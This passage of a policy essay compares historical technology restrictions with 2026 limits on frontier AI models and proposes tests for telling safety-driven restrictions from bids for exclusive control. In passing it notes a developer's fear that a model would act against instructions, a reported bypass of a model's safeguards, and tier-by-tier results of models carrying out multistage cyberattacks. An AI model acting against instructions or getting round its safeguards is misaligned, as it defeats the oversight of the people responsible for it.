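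In April, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely at the US government's request, including those taken since 9 March. It said it would release some case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet said the government had asked every provider to do this, but Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* reports that the government had not contacted the others.

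The danger to troops was real. Iran had bought a Chinese-built satellite in September 2024 and used it to watch American bases, according to leaked Iranian documents described in Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. China's foreign ministry denies that its commercial satellites helped Iran's attacks. The leaked documents also weaken the case for the restriction, because they show that Iran had another source of images. Planet's large fleet could still have given Iran more frequent images than a single satellite, so the restriction may have reduced the danger somewhat.

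The pictures had also embarrassed the government. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that journalists used them in the first days of the war to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school, killing 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed this. The pictures also revealed more damage to American bases than officials had admitted. In Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, said the restriction seemed to affect the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield.

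The later changes fit both explanations. By early July, Planet had restored access to about 250,000 images, some almost four months old, of nearly 800 Iranian military sites. The images showed damage from American and Israeli strikes. Limits on most of the surrounding region stayed in place, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). That region includes both the damaged American bases and the soldiers on them. The safety of American troops explains the limits on Gaza and Lebanon less well, because they covered areas where US forces are not officially stationed, as Abdel-Ghani (2026) points out in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

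Journalists had worse substitutes than Iran did. Some newsrooms switched to free images from Europe's Copernicus programme. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reports that careful analysis of these images can sometimes reveal as much as commercial ones do. But the Copernicus images are much less detailed, and investigators often need detail to work out which weapon hit a building.

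In early December, commercial satellite companies were still limiting images of the Middle East. The House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The government is these companies' largest customer, so it can achieve a great deal by asking, without issuing an order that somebody could challenge in court.

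### Nuclear fuel for Tarapur

A nuclear power station needs regular fuel, so the fuel's supplier keeps some control over the station for decades. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur plant with enriched uranium for 30 years. American companies built the plant's two reactors, which started selling electricity in 1969.

In 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that used heavy water supplied by the United States. According to the Indian think tank CAPS (2024), Washington saw this as a betrayal of trust, while India called the test peaceful and said it had broken no contract.

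US shipments of nuclear fuel to India did not stop at once. Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Lok Sabha (1978), the lower house of India's parliament, that 7.6 tonnes of fuel due in September 1977 was late because the US Congress was debating a new non-proliferation law. President Carter had promised the parliament in January that the shipments would come, but the US nuclear regulator still had to license them.

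The new law passed in March 1978. After a two-year transition, countries could get American nuclear fuel only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India refused. The United States was therefore withholding fuel from Tarapur, which was already under inspection, to gain influence over facilities that were not. In 1980, Carter approved two more shipments against the regulator's advice, and the Senate let them go ahead by two votes.

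In 1982, the two governments agreed that France would take over the fuel supply. French fuel arrived in May 1983, ten years before the American contract was due to end. According to Business India (1993), an embargo on spare parts had also forced the plant to reduce each reactor's output from 210 to 160 megawatts.

France announced in 1993 that it too would stop supplying uranium to India. Some Indian officials thought this was a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). India later bought fuel from China and Russia.

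Rajagopala Chidambaram, a leading Indian nuclear scientist, wrote in his memoir that the restrictions pushed the country towards self-reliance (The Tribune's *1974 curbs pushed India to nuclear self-reliance*). This is partly true, because Indian engineers had to make equipment they could no longer import. But he helped run the programme and had reason to be proud of it. India had also chosen self-reliance before the restrictions. Desai said in 1978 that Tarapur was the only Indian power station that needed enriched uranium, because the others used different designs. At Tarapur, India mostly replaced one foreign supplier with another.

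The cutoff did not stop India's weapons programme, and India tested more bombs in 1998. It may have discouraged other countries from trying the same thing, though that is hard to measure. In the nuclear deal of 2005–2008, the United States agreed to supply fuel again, largely giving up the condition over which it had stopped. India opened its civilian plants to inspectors but kept its military ones closed.

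### Lessons the cases support

Officials mostly believed the reasons they gave and were mostly right about the danger. Accurate navigation does guide missiles, and satellite images do help armies choose targets. Ukraine in 2025 is the exception, because the government gave no safety reason. The restrictions were less successful at keeping the technology from the people officials worried about most. Iran had a Chinese satellite, and anyone abroad could download PGP. The people who lost access were often bystanders, such as foreign bank customers or archaeologists working near Israel. We can't count the attacks that a restriction prevented, so its benefits are harder to see than its harms.

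Restrictions also tended to outlast the best argument for them. The limit on images of Israel stayed at 2 metres for about eight years after foreign companies began selling much sharper images. The US government ended GPS degradation after finding a more precise way to deny the signal, relaxed encryption rules under pressure from companies and courts, and changed course on Tarapur because it wanted better relations with India. It never ended any of these major restrictions simply by announcing that the danger had passed. When a gatekeeper calls an AI restriction temporary, it is worth asking what would make the gatekeeper lift it.

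Restrictions encouraged substitutes, which arrived sooner when they were easier to make or obtain. Copying an encryption program such as PGP took minutes, and finding another seller of uranium took a few years. Europe began offering services from Galileo, its alternative to GPS, only in 2016. A frontier model is closer to a satellite system than to PGP, because training one takes scarce chips and a lot of money. But a country that loses access to an American model can already download Chinese ones, whereas civilians in 1990 had no complete alternative to GPS.

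Four cases are too few to show how often restrictions succeed. They are also well known partly because they caused arguments, so a restriction that worked without controversy would be less likely to appear here.

### Where AI differs

A GPS satellite broadcasts to everyone and cannot identify who receives its signal, so Selective Availability could not single out one foreign army. It ended on all the satellites at once, according to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001). The provider of a hosted AI model can remove one user and keep serving the rest, much as the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts.

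This precision could make AI restrictions much fairer than the older ones, because a provider could stop a criminal without inconveniencing millions of honest users. But it also makes punishing a critic or a competitor easier, because other customers notice nothing and have no reason to complain. When the US government degraded GPS, American sailors and pilots lost accuracy along with other users, and some pressed for a change.

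Restricting access precisely depends on knowing who the users are. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners quickly enough to comply with the June 2026 directive, so it cut off everyone. Better identity checks would have let Americans keep their access, but would also make it easier to exclude a particular nationality in the future.

Cutting off a hosted model also takes effect much faster than cutting off fuel did at Tarapur, which could run for a while on the fuel it had. Ukraine's analysts could still use images they had already downloaded. A company that loses access to a hosted model keeps only the answers it already has.

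Published weights are much more like PGP, because nobody can withdraw the copies people already have. Unlike PGP, though, they still leave suppliers some control. Running a large model takes expensive chips, which a government can restrict. A downloaded model also falls behind as soon as developers release better ones, while a good encryption program can stay useful for decades.

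## Tests for telling a safety restriction from exclusive control

The most useful test of a restriction is whether it would have taken the same form if safety had been the gatekeeper's only aim. A cautious developer and a power-seeking one would both restrict a dangerous model, so they are more likely to differ over details, such as who gets an exemption and when the restriction ends.

An observer can test whether a restriction serves safety or exclusive control by imagining a second gatekeeper with the same model and the same evidence of danger, but nothing to gain from keeping anyone out. Suppose a hypothetical company, Orrin, has a model that writes exploits. Orrin vets everyone who wants to use it and makes approved customers promise not to buy rival models. The second gatekeeper would probably vet users too, but would have no reason to demand the promise.

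### Mixed motives

A restriction can be about both safety and control when the same people want both. Asawa and Gonzalez accept that developers may warn of danger in good faith, but think nobody can fully separate those warnings from the developers' interest in limiting competition.

It works better to ask about each rule twice, once for each motive:

| Orrin's rule | Would safety alone explain it? | Would advantage alone explain it? |
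|---|---|---|
| Orrin vets users | Yes | Yes |
| Customers promise not to buy rival models | No | Yes |
| Orrin's own researchers can't use the model until outsiders have tested it | Yes | No |

Safety justifies the vetting rule, so the fact that Orrin may profit from it is no reason to end it. The promise is the part to challenge. The third rule is evidence that Orrin cares about safety, because it requires the company to give something up.

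### Eight tests

Human rights lawyers have a similar problem, because a government that limits people's rights usually gives a respectable reason. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984) require the state to justify any limit. They also forbid it to use a limit for any purpose other than the official one, and require it to use the least restrictive means that will work. Australia's Attorney-General's Department adds that the means must be rationally connected to the objective.

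These rules bind states, so they apply to a company only by analogy. Most of the following tests adapt them.

| Test | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the gatekeeper measure the danger before cutting access? | Dated results show what the model adds to existing tools | The gatekeeper asserts a danger and tests later or never |
| 2. Does the limit match the dangerous function? | It blocks exploit writing and leaves other work alone | It blocks a whole model because of one function |
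| 3. Does it bind the gatekeeper and its friends? | Exemptions cover only stated tasks | Staff, investors or allies use the model freely |
| 4. Does the gatekeeper publish its criteria? | Applicants can predict the decision | Access goes to undefined "trusted partners" |
| 5. Can users appeal? | An independent reviewer can reverse the decision | The original team has the last word |
| 6. Does it expire? | It ends unless the gatekeeper gives new reasons | It lasts until the gatekeeper chooses to end it |
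| 7. Does the gatekeeper lift it once equal models are freely available? | It names a comparison and acts on it | It keeps the limit although anyone can download an equal |
| 8. Would a milder measure do? | It explains why milder measures failed or would fail | It starts with the strictest |

### Measuring the danger first

A useful measurement shows how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. If, hypothetically, novices complete a simulated attack 40% of the time with the restricted model and 35% of the time with a free one, the restriction lowers their success rate by only five percentage points.

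Some estimates of danger also deserve more confidence than others. Brooks (2025) argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that governments should restrict a model only when they have confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce at lower cost. He also wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. About seven months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An estimate of danger can quickly become too low or too high, so the gatekeeper needs to measure each new model.

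A gatekeeper can't always wait for complete results, because nobody can undo an attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right but say it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does. They require an even stronger one if a government burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses its normal procedures. The June order against Fable was arguably a precaution that did both.

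Publishing the evidence can also help attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by this reason for secrecy, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he called the company's "trust us" a big problem. A gatekeeper can partly meet the objection by publishing a hash of its results, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who sees the file later can recalculate the code and confirm that the results haven't changed. The hash doesn't show that the results are correct, so an outside tester should still see them when the hash is published.

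### Matching the limit to the function

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* warns against using worries about frontier systems to justify restricting systems that pose little risk. A restriction can also exclude people who should have access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, criticises developers for looking at a capability's harmful uses without checking whether important defenders could use it safely. It recommends promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous by default to everyone except selected defenders.

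Blocking exploit requests in Fable met this test better than removing Fable altogether. But much cyber work is dual-use, and a narrow filter may be easier to get around, so a gatekeeper can sincerely impose a broad limit for safety. The safety rationale is more convincing if the gatekeeper narrows the limit as its filters improve, and less convincing if the limit covers work that only competitors would want to do.

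### Binding the gatekeeper and its friends

Some exemptions are necessary because someone has to use a model to test it. If Orrin's safety testers have access and its product teams don't, the exemption fits the stated reason. If its researchers also use the model to build the next one, the exemption gives Orrin an advantage that safety doesn't require.

Exempting staff makes less sense if the developer fears that the model itself will act against instructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

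An observer can test for favouritism by comparing pairs of similar applicants. Suppose two hospital-software firms have the same size and security record, but one owns shares in Orrin. If only the shareholder gets access, a reviewer may have made a mistake, but if the same thing happens in nine pairs out of ten, Orrin should have to explain it. Orrin could reply that it has worked with its investors for years and knows their security better. That would be a fair reason to admit them first, but other firms should be able to earn the same trust by passing an inspection.

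### Criteria and appeal

The Attorney-General's Department says rules should be precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour, and shouldn't give officials unlimited discretion. A simple check is to give the published criteria and twenty sample applications to two people who don't work for the gatekeeper. If they often disagree about whom to admit, the criteria leave the real decision to the gatekeeper.

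As with bans, the gatekeeper can publish what an honest applicant has to prove but keep its detection methods secret from fraudsters, who can read the criteria too.

Who applies the criteria also matters. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that developers can classify their own systems quickly, but without independent verification. Legal thresholds have more authority but are coarse and slow to change. The paper therefore recommends that an independent body certify the classification.

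An appeal needs a reviewer who can see the evidence and reverse the decision. The Siracusa Principles say that in an emergency, the authorities' own view of what is necessary can't be conclusive. A ruling that comes too late to end a short restriction could still prevent a second one.

A fair procedure doesn't show that a restriction is necessary. Orrin could publish clear criteria, hear every appeal promptly and still restrict a model that poses no danger. The fourth and fifth tests are therefore better at detecting favouritism than unnecessary restrictions.

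### Expiry and equal models

If a restriction has an expiry date, the gatekeeper must justify extending it. Otherwise, excluded users must show that the danger has passed, usually without seeing the evidence. The United Nations principles similarly call for prompt, periodic and independent review of emergency measures.

A gatekeeper can also set a condition for ending a restriction instead of a date. In May, Anthropic said it looked forward to a general release of Mythos-class models once it had developed far stronger safeguards. That was better than no condition, but only Anthropic could decide when the safeguards were strong enough. Attackers can wait for a fixed date, so it is safer if the date triggers a review that can extend the restriction for a stated reason.

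Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a restriction mostly burdens honest users. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers may then prefer to promote access among defenders while monitoring for misuse where possible. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail by just over four months, so a restriction that began on 1 January would reach this point in May. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by the Stimson Center, estimates six to nine months, which would mean between July and October. Both estimates are general, so the gatekeeper still has to compare the models on the restricted function.

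Two rival developers could abuse this test by each using the other's expected release as an excuse to release a dangerous model. For this reason, only models that people can already get should count.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes restrictions on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from restrictions on whatever model is currently the best. Matching a fixed capability becomes much cheaper within a few years of its first appearance, so a gatekeeper worried about misuse should release older capabilities as they spread. If it always restricts its newest model, whatever that model can do, the restriction corresponds more closely to its lead over competitors than to any particular danger.

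That doesn't prove the gatekeeper wants control. Toner limits her argument to misuse, and someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI may have good reason to restrict the most advanced systems. But the gatekeeper should then give that reason instead of talking about hackers.

### Hardening systems instead of restricting models

Monitoring a model's use, filtering requests and checking identities are all milder measures than withholding it. Another is making the targets of misuse harder to damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. It defines resilience as the capacity to adapt.

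The Stimson Center's case for hardening runs as follows:

1. Other developers, including makers of open models, will soon match any restricted model, so a restriction works only for a short time.
2. Safeguards never reduce the chance of misuse to zero, and the total risk grows as more people use AI.
3. Governments that concentrate on restrictions neglect defence. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million for 2027.
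4. Restrictions also concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, while better defences protect people whoever controls the models.

It therefore recommends that governments and companies patch faster and detect intruders by their behaviour, which works even against unknown flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years and that anyone could download. Defenders used the same tools to find and repair flaws first, though Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet.

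The main reply is that patching takes time. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted bug hunting. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned of a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Some old systems can't receive updates and need replacing or extra protection, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for 'vulnerability patch wave'*.

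Other defences are even less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience against AI as "uneven and largely untested".

Toner's proposal combines the two approaches. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". A short restriction can lengthen this buffer, but the benefit depends on what defenders do in the meantime. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country's essential software has 1,000 serious flaws and engineers repair 20 a week. A 17-week delay lets them repair 340. Doubling either the delay or the number of engineers would let them repair 680, but adding engineers wouldn't prolong the restriction.

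Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive together. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos. The two sides are closer than they first appear, so a gatekeeper can satisfy both by pairing a short restriction with serious help for defenders. A gatekeeper that restricts a model but does nothing to repair what the model could attack fails the eighth test.

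When the gatekeeper is a government, failing this test is weak evidence that it wants control. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. A government may choose restriction simply because it is bad at carrying out the alternatives.

### Combining the tests with odds

Few restrictions pass or fail every test, so an observer needs a way to weigh mixed results. One method compares two explanations: either safety alone explains the restriction's form, or some part of it needs another aim. The observer chooses starting odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each observation:

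likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if safety alone explains the form ÷ chance of it otherwise

A ratio below 1 is evidence of an aim other than safety. Suppose an observer of Orrin starts with odds of 3 to 1 for safety and makes three observations. The numbers are invented.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Odds for safety alone | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 3 to 1 | 75% |
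| Orrin published no tests of the danger | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| A security researcher says the model isn't dangerous | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 38% |
| The restriction has no expiry date | 0.8 | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |

The observer now thinks it likely that Orrin had another aim. But if the researcher never tried the model and doubts the danger only because Orrin published no tests, her statement repeats the first observation, and the observer should leave it out. The odds then become 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to 1, or about 55%, so safety alone is again slightly more likely than not.

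Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures what an observation adds to those already counted. If the researcher had also run a small test of her own, her statement might have a ratio of 0.7. The odds would then be 0.84 to 1, a probability of about 46%.

The eight tests overlap in the same way. A company that restricted a model in a hurry may have published no criteria, set up no appeal and forgotten to set an end date, and haste could explain all three failures. It is safer to group failures that probably share a cause and count each group once.

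Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that when developers warn about AI, some people take this as proof that the danger is serious and others as proof of a financial motive. If developers motivated by safety and developers motivated by money would give the same warning, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it hardly changes the odds.

The starting odds should also be chosen carefully, because they affect the result. With the same three independent observations, someone who started at 1 to 1 would finish at about 14%, and someone who started at 9 to 1 would finish at about 59%. The calculation can't settle their disagreement, but they can see from it that they disagree more about the gatekeeper's record than about the new evidence.

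### Passing the tests for show

A gatekeeper that knows the tests can prepare for them. It can publish criteria but reserve the right to ignore them, set up an appeals panel that never reverses a decision, or renew an expiring restriction automatically. A developer that picks its own evaluators can also choose friendly ones.

A test is hard to fake when a gatekeeper seeking control would have to give up more to pass it than a sincere one would. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal and applied them to AI. The examples below apply these signals to access restrictions.

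| Kind of cost | Example | How a gatekeeper could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, through a public promise | Announce that the restriction ends on 1 June | Cite a new danger and extend it |
| Sunk cost, paid at the start | Fund a testing centre that it doesn't control | Pay a sum too small to matter to a rich company |
| Instalment cost, paid over time | Let outsiders inspect usage records every month | Stop once public attention fades |
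| Reducible cost, paid first and recovered later | Build an expensive vetting system that eventually attracts customers | Build it for the customers in the first place |

The third test is probably the hardest to fake. If Orrin keeps its own researchers off the model for four months, it gives up the lead that a company seeking control would want from the restriction. A sincere company loses the same lead but values it less than safety. Outsiders must be able to check the researchers' access, though, because a company can easily make a promise that no one can verify. Published criteria and an appeal form are the easiest to fake, and observers learn more from decisions on real applications.

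A restriction's expiry is much harder to fake if someone other than the developer controls renewal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage in AI to crush them. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action difficult or impossible afterwards. The US government made a similar commitment when it bought GPS satellites that couldn't degrade the civilian signal. An AI developer could give an independent body sole power to extend a restriction.

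Publishing the weights would be an even stronger guarantee, but it would also expose people to whatever danger justified the restriction. While that danger lasts, observers shouldn't count a refusal to publish them as a failed test.

### Who holds the capability

The log should record a restriction's effect separately, whatever the tests suggest about motive. This entry should state who holds the capability and whether their control is exclusive.

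The two entries can support opposite conclusions. Orrin could drop its promise clause, pass all eight tests and still have exclusive control, like Halden, the invented company that sincerely feared sabotage of water plants. A rival that cuts off a customer out of spite fails most of the tests, but gains little control if five other companies sell an equally good model.

Some developers may soon be in Orrin's position. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios, reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether their most advanced internal models are safe to release. If they are right, keeping those models private is the responsible choice, but it also leaves a few companies with abilities that nobody else has.

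Letting a government decide who can use a model doesn't necessarily widen access. An excluded company still lacks the model, and may now have to persuade officials as well as the developer.

A sincere gatekeeper with exclusive control needs outside checks as much as an insincere one, because its directors can change their minds and their successors may have different aims. Those checks could include giving inspectors full access to the model and legally requiring Orrin to serve every qualified customer. Neither requires proof that Orrin acted in bad faith.

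## A worked assessment of access in 2026, and how the indicator misleads

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government all restricted frontier models between April and early December 2026. The table shows the delay for six of these restrictions and the test on which each did worst.

| Restriction | Start | General access | Delay | Weakest point on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-level coding | 7 April | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 63 days | Anthropic invited the users and published no criteria |
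| Exploit writing with Mythos | 7 April | Not by 25 November | 232 days or more | Glasswing members skip the check that newcomers face |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July (controls lifted 30 June) | 19 days (controls lasted 18) | Commerce restricted a whole model over one bypass |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | OpenAI and the government published no criteria |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | Google set no end date |
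| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days | Google limited the whole model, not just its cyber functions |

The two delays counted from 7 April are minimums. Anthropic wrote that day that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, and OpenBSD had published its fix for the bug the model found by 25 March. Someone was therefore using the model at least 76 days before Fable 5 went on sale. The delay for exploit writing has no end date yet, because on 25 November Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations.

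Google's dates are firmer. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported Argon's limited test on the day it began, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access 13 days later. For Carbon, Google's next and stronger model, *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (Newsbricks, 2026) gives the dates of both the limited test and general access, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) confirms the general access date. Consumers need a subscription costing at least $100 a month to use Carbon, but they don't need anyone's approval, so the model counts as generally available.

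Leaving out the suspension, the four delays other than exploit writing average about 26 days. Including exploit writing raises the average to at least 67 days, but the median stays at 13. Five delays are too few to predict the next one, especially since two of them concern the same model.

### More partners, but unequal access

Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations in April to roughly 200 in June, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The new members reportedly included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (*Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, SiliconANGLE, 2026). The June count is the latest available. Google's Fairwind Program still had about 650 partners in November, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier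 subscribers* (Hindustan Times).

A fourfold increase in eight weeks is fast, but Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing had reached 0.1% of that number.

Since October, organisations have been able to apply instead of waiting for an invitation, and Anthropic has admitted some that have little to do with critical infrastructure. One is Interact Software, a maker of workplace intranets, which announced its admission in *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). Its security team has Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers.

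Counting that company as one more organisation with Mythos would exaggerate what it can do. Anthropic tested how much each tier permits by giving Opus 5.5 ten multistage cyber operations, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results:

- Without vetting, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
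- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

The gap between an unvetted customer and a Red Team customer using the same model was therefore 68 percentage points, and Defense Access closed only eight points of it. The test consists of attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant for, so it understates how much that tier helps with ordinary defence. But it shows that breadth of access needs to be counted separately for each tier.

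### What widened and what stayed narrow

On an optimistic reading of these figures, developers restricted new models briefly and then sold them. Three of the five delays lasted less than two weeks, and the public got a model that could code at Mythos's level in nine weeks.

In support of the pessimistic reading, Anthropic still withheld the function it considered most dangerous from unvetted customers after almost eight months. The US government also gained a say over users that it didn't have in April. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the government and Anthropic now jointly review every member of the company's top tier. When Commerce lifted the June controls, it reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). How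 much say the government has is unclear, because CNBC's report that it would approve early partners is still unconfirmed.

Both readings are correct because they describe different kinds of work. Accountants and programmers lost access to very little in 2026, and only briefly. People who write exploits for a living depended on a few gatekeepers for access all year.

### Three restrictions scored

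The next table gives scores for Anthropic's Mythos programme, the June directive and OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor. The percentages are judgments about whether safety alone explains the form of each restriction. Low confidence means that one new document could easily change the score.

| Restriction | Chance that safety alone explains it | Confidence | Control the gatekeeper gained | Confidence |
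|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos programme | 65% | Medium | Large in April, moderate by November | High |
| Directive of 12 June | 40% | Low | Small over existing abilities, large over access to future models | Medium |
| Cursor cutoff | 10% | High | Small | High |

The Mythos programme scores fairly well on motive because access widened in stages, as we would expect if the motive were safety. Glasswing members moved into the top tier automatically, which counts against the programme, but that might have been for convenience, so the score is still above 50%.

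The programme's effect was large at first because nobody else sold a model that wrote exploits nearly as well. By November, OpenAI and Google were offering restricted cyber models too, so control had passed from one company to a small group. An applicant Anthropic refused could try the other two, though both had similar rules for individuals.

The directive is the hardest to score. One way to reach 40% is to start from even odds and multiply by a ratio for each of four observations:

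- The order covered two whole models although the reported bypass was narrow (0.6).
- The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities (0.5).
- It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later (1.5).
- It withdrew the order once Anthropic had a new classifier (1.5).

The resulting odds are 0.675 to 1, a probability of about 40%. The second observation rests on press reports, and without it the probability rises to 57%. Officials' public statements don't help much. Sobhan reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended, but an official might say that out of either fear or a desire for control.

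The directive's effect is clearer than its motive. Other strong models stayed on sale throughout, so most users had a substitute for Fable. But the government showed that it could stop a model within hours, and every developer now has to consider that before a launch.

The Cursor cutoff scores lowest because OpenAI's reasons were about contracts and competition. It still scores above zero because a rival that copied the model might leave out its safeguards. OpenAI gained little control, since Cursor's users could have switched to another developer's model.

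Someone looking only for bad motives would have worried most about Cursor, the case with the weakest safety explanation, even though it gave its gatekeeper little control. The case with the strongest explanation gave Anthropic a great deal of control for several months.

### Kimi K3 and the value of a few months

Substitutes have a large effect on these scores, and the most important new one in 2026 was Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot AI unveiled it on 17 July, 38 days after Fable 5 went on sale and 101 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called it "concerning" and argued that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American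 rules.

The gap had reopened by November. Hindustan Times reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on an index of general ability, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The lag will look shorter just after a strong Chinese release than just after an American one, so a single comparison is a poor guide to its size.

General ability is also a poor guide to exploit writing or bug finding. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that a sixth of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. This claim is second-hand and comes from the seller. If it's right, at least one other model had found each of the remaining bugs. The other models would then be nearly adequate substitutes for an attacker, who needs only one good flaw, but a defender who relied on them would miss a sixth of the bugs he has to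 repair.

People who rely on open weights are further behind vetted users than the usual estimates suggest, because those estimates normally compare open models with public ones:

lag behind vetted users = lag behind the best public model + access delay

Mozilla estimated the lag for open-weight models at just over four months. Adding the 76 days by which use of Mythos Preview preceded Fable gives about six and a half months. If Kimi K3 really matched Mythos Preview, the lag was the 101 days between their announcements, or a little over three months. A range of three to seven months is therefore reasonable for general work, but it is a guess for exploit writing.

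A lead that long matters a lot in cybersecurity because finding flaws is so fast. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is higher because only some partners supplied data. A criminal group with sole access to the model for those four months could have collected a very large stock of flaws that nobody else knew about.

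Patching a flaw takes much longer than writing an exploit for it. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Organisations take a median of 43 days to patch a known flaw fully, so a three-month lead is about two such periods and a seven-month lead is about five. Approved defenders can use that time to make repairs that last after the lead ends.

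For other work, a delay of a few months may hardly matter. A law firm that gets a better drafting tool in October instead of June loses some convenience, but it can start using the tool at once and is then no worse off than its competitors.

However, the lead continues after one ability spreads. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mozilla found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding Firefox flaws. Someone who relies on open weights may eventually get each model's abilities and still always face a better-equipped opponent.

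### False alarms

A shortage of computing power can look like a decision to keep people out. An observer might have recorded the two-week limit on Fable 5 in paid subscriptions as the start of a deliberate restriction. A real shortage affects everyone on the same plan and eases when the company gets more chips. An observer has more reason for alarm if favoured customers keep their access or if the limit outlasts the shortage.

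A different mistake occurs when a company restricts access to comply with the law and is recorded in the log as the gatekeeper. On the evening of 12 June, customers saw only that Anthropic had turned off its best models. Anthropic was complying with a government order, as Fable's return the day after Commerce withdrew the controls confirmed. The shutdown was therefore a sign of the government's control over access rather than Anthropic's.

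Staged launches are the hardest to recognise while they are happening. On 2 November, access to Gemini 4 Carbon looked much like access to Mythos Preview in April, since both developers had given their strongest model to selected cyber defenders. Eight days later, Carbon was on general sale. The best early sign of a staged launch is a stated plan for the next group of users. Schenck reported on the first day of Argon's test that Google intended to extend access to subscribers, whereas Anthropic said from the start that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

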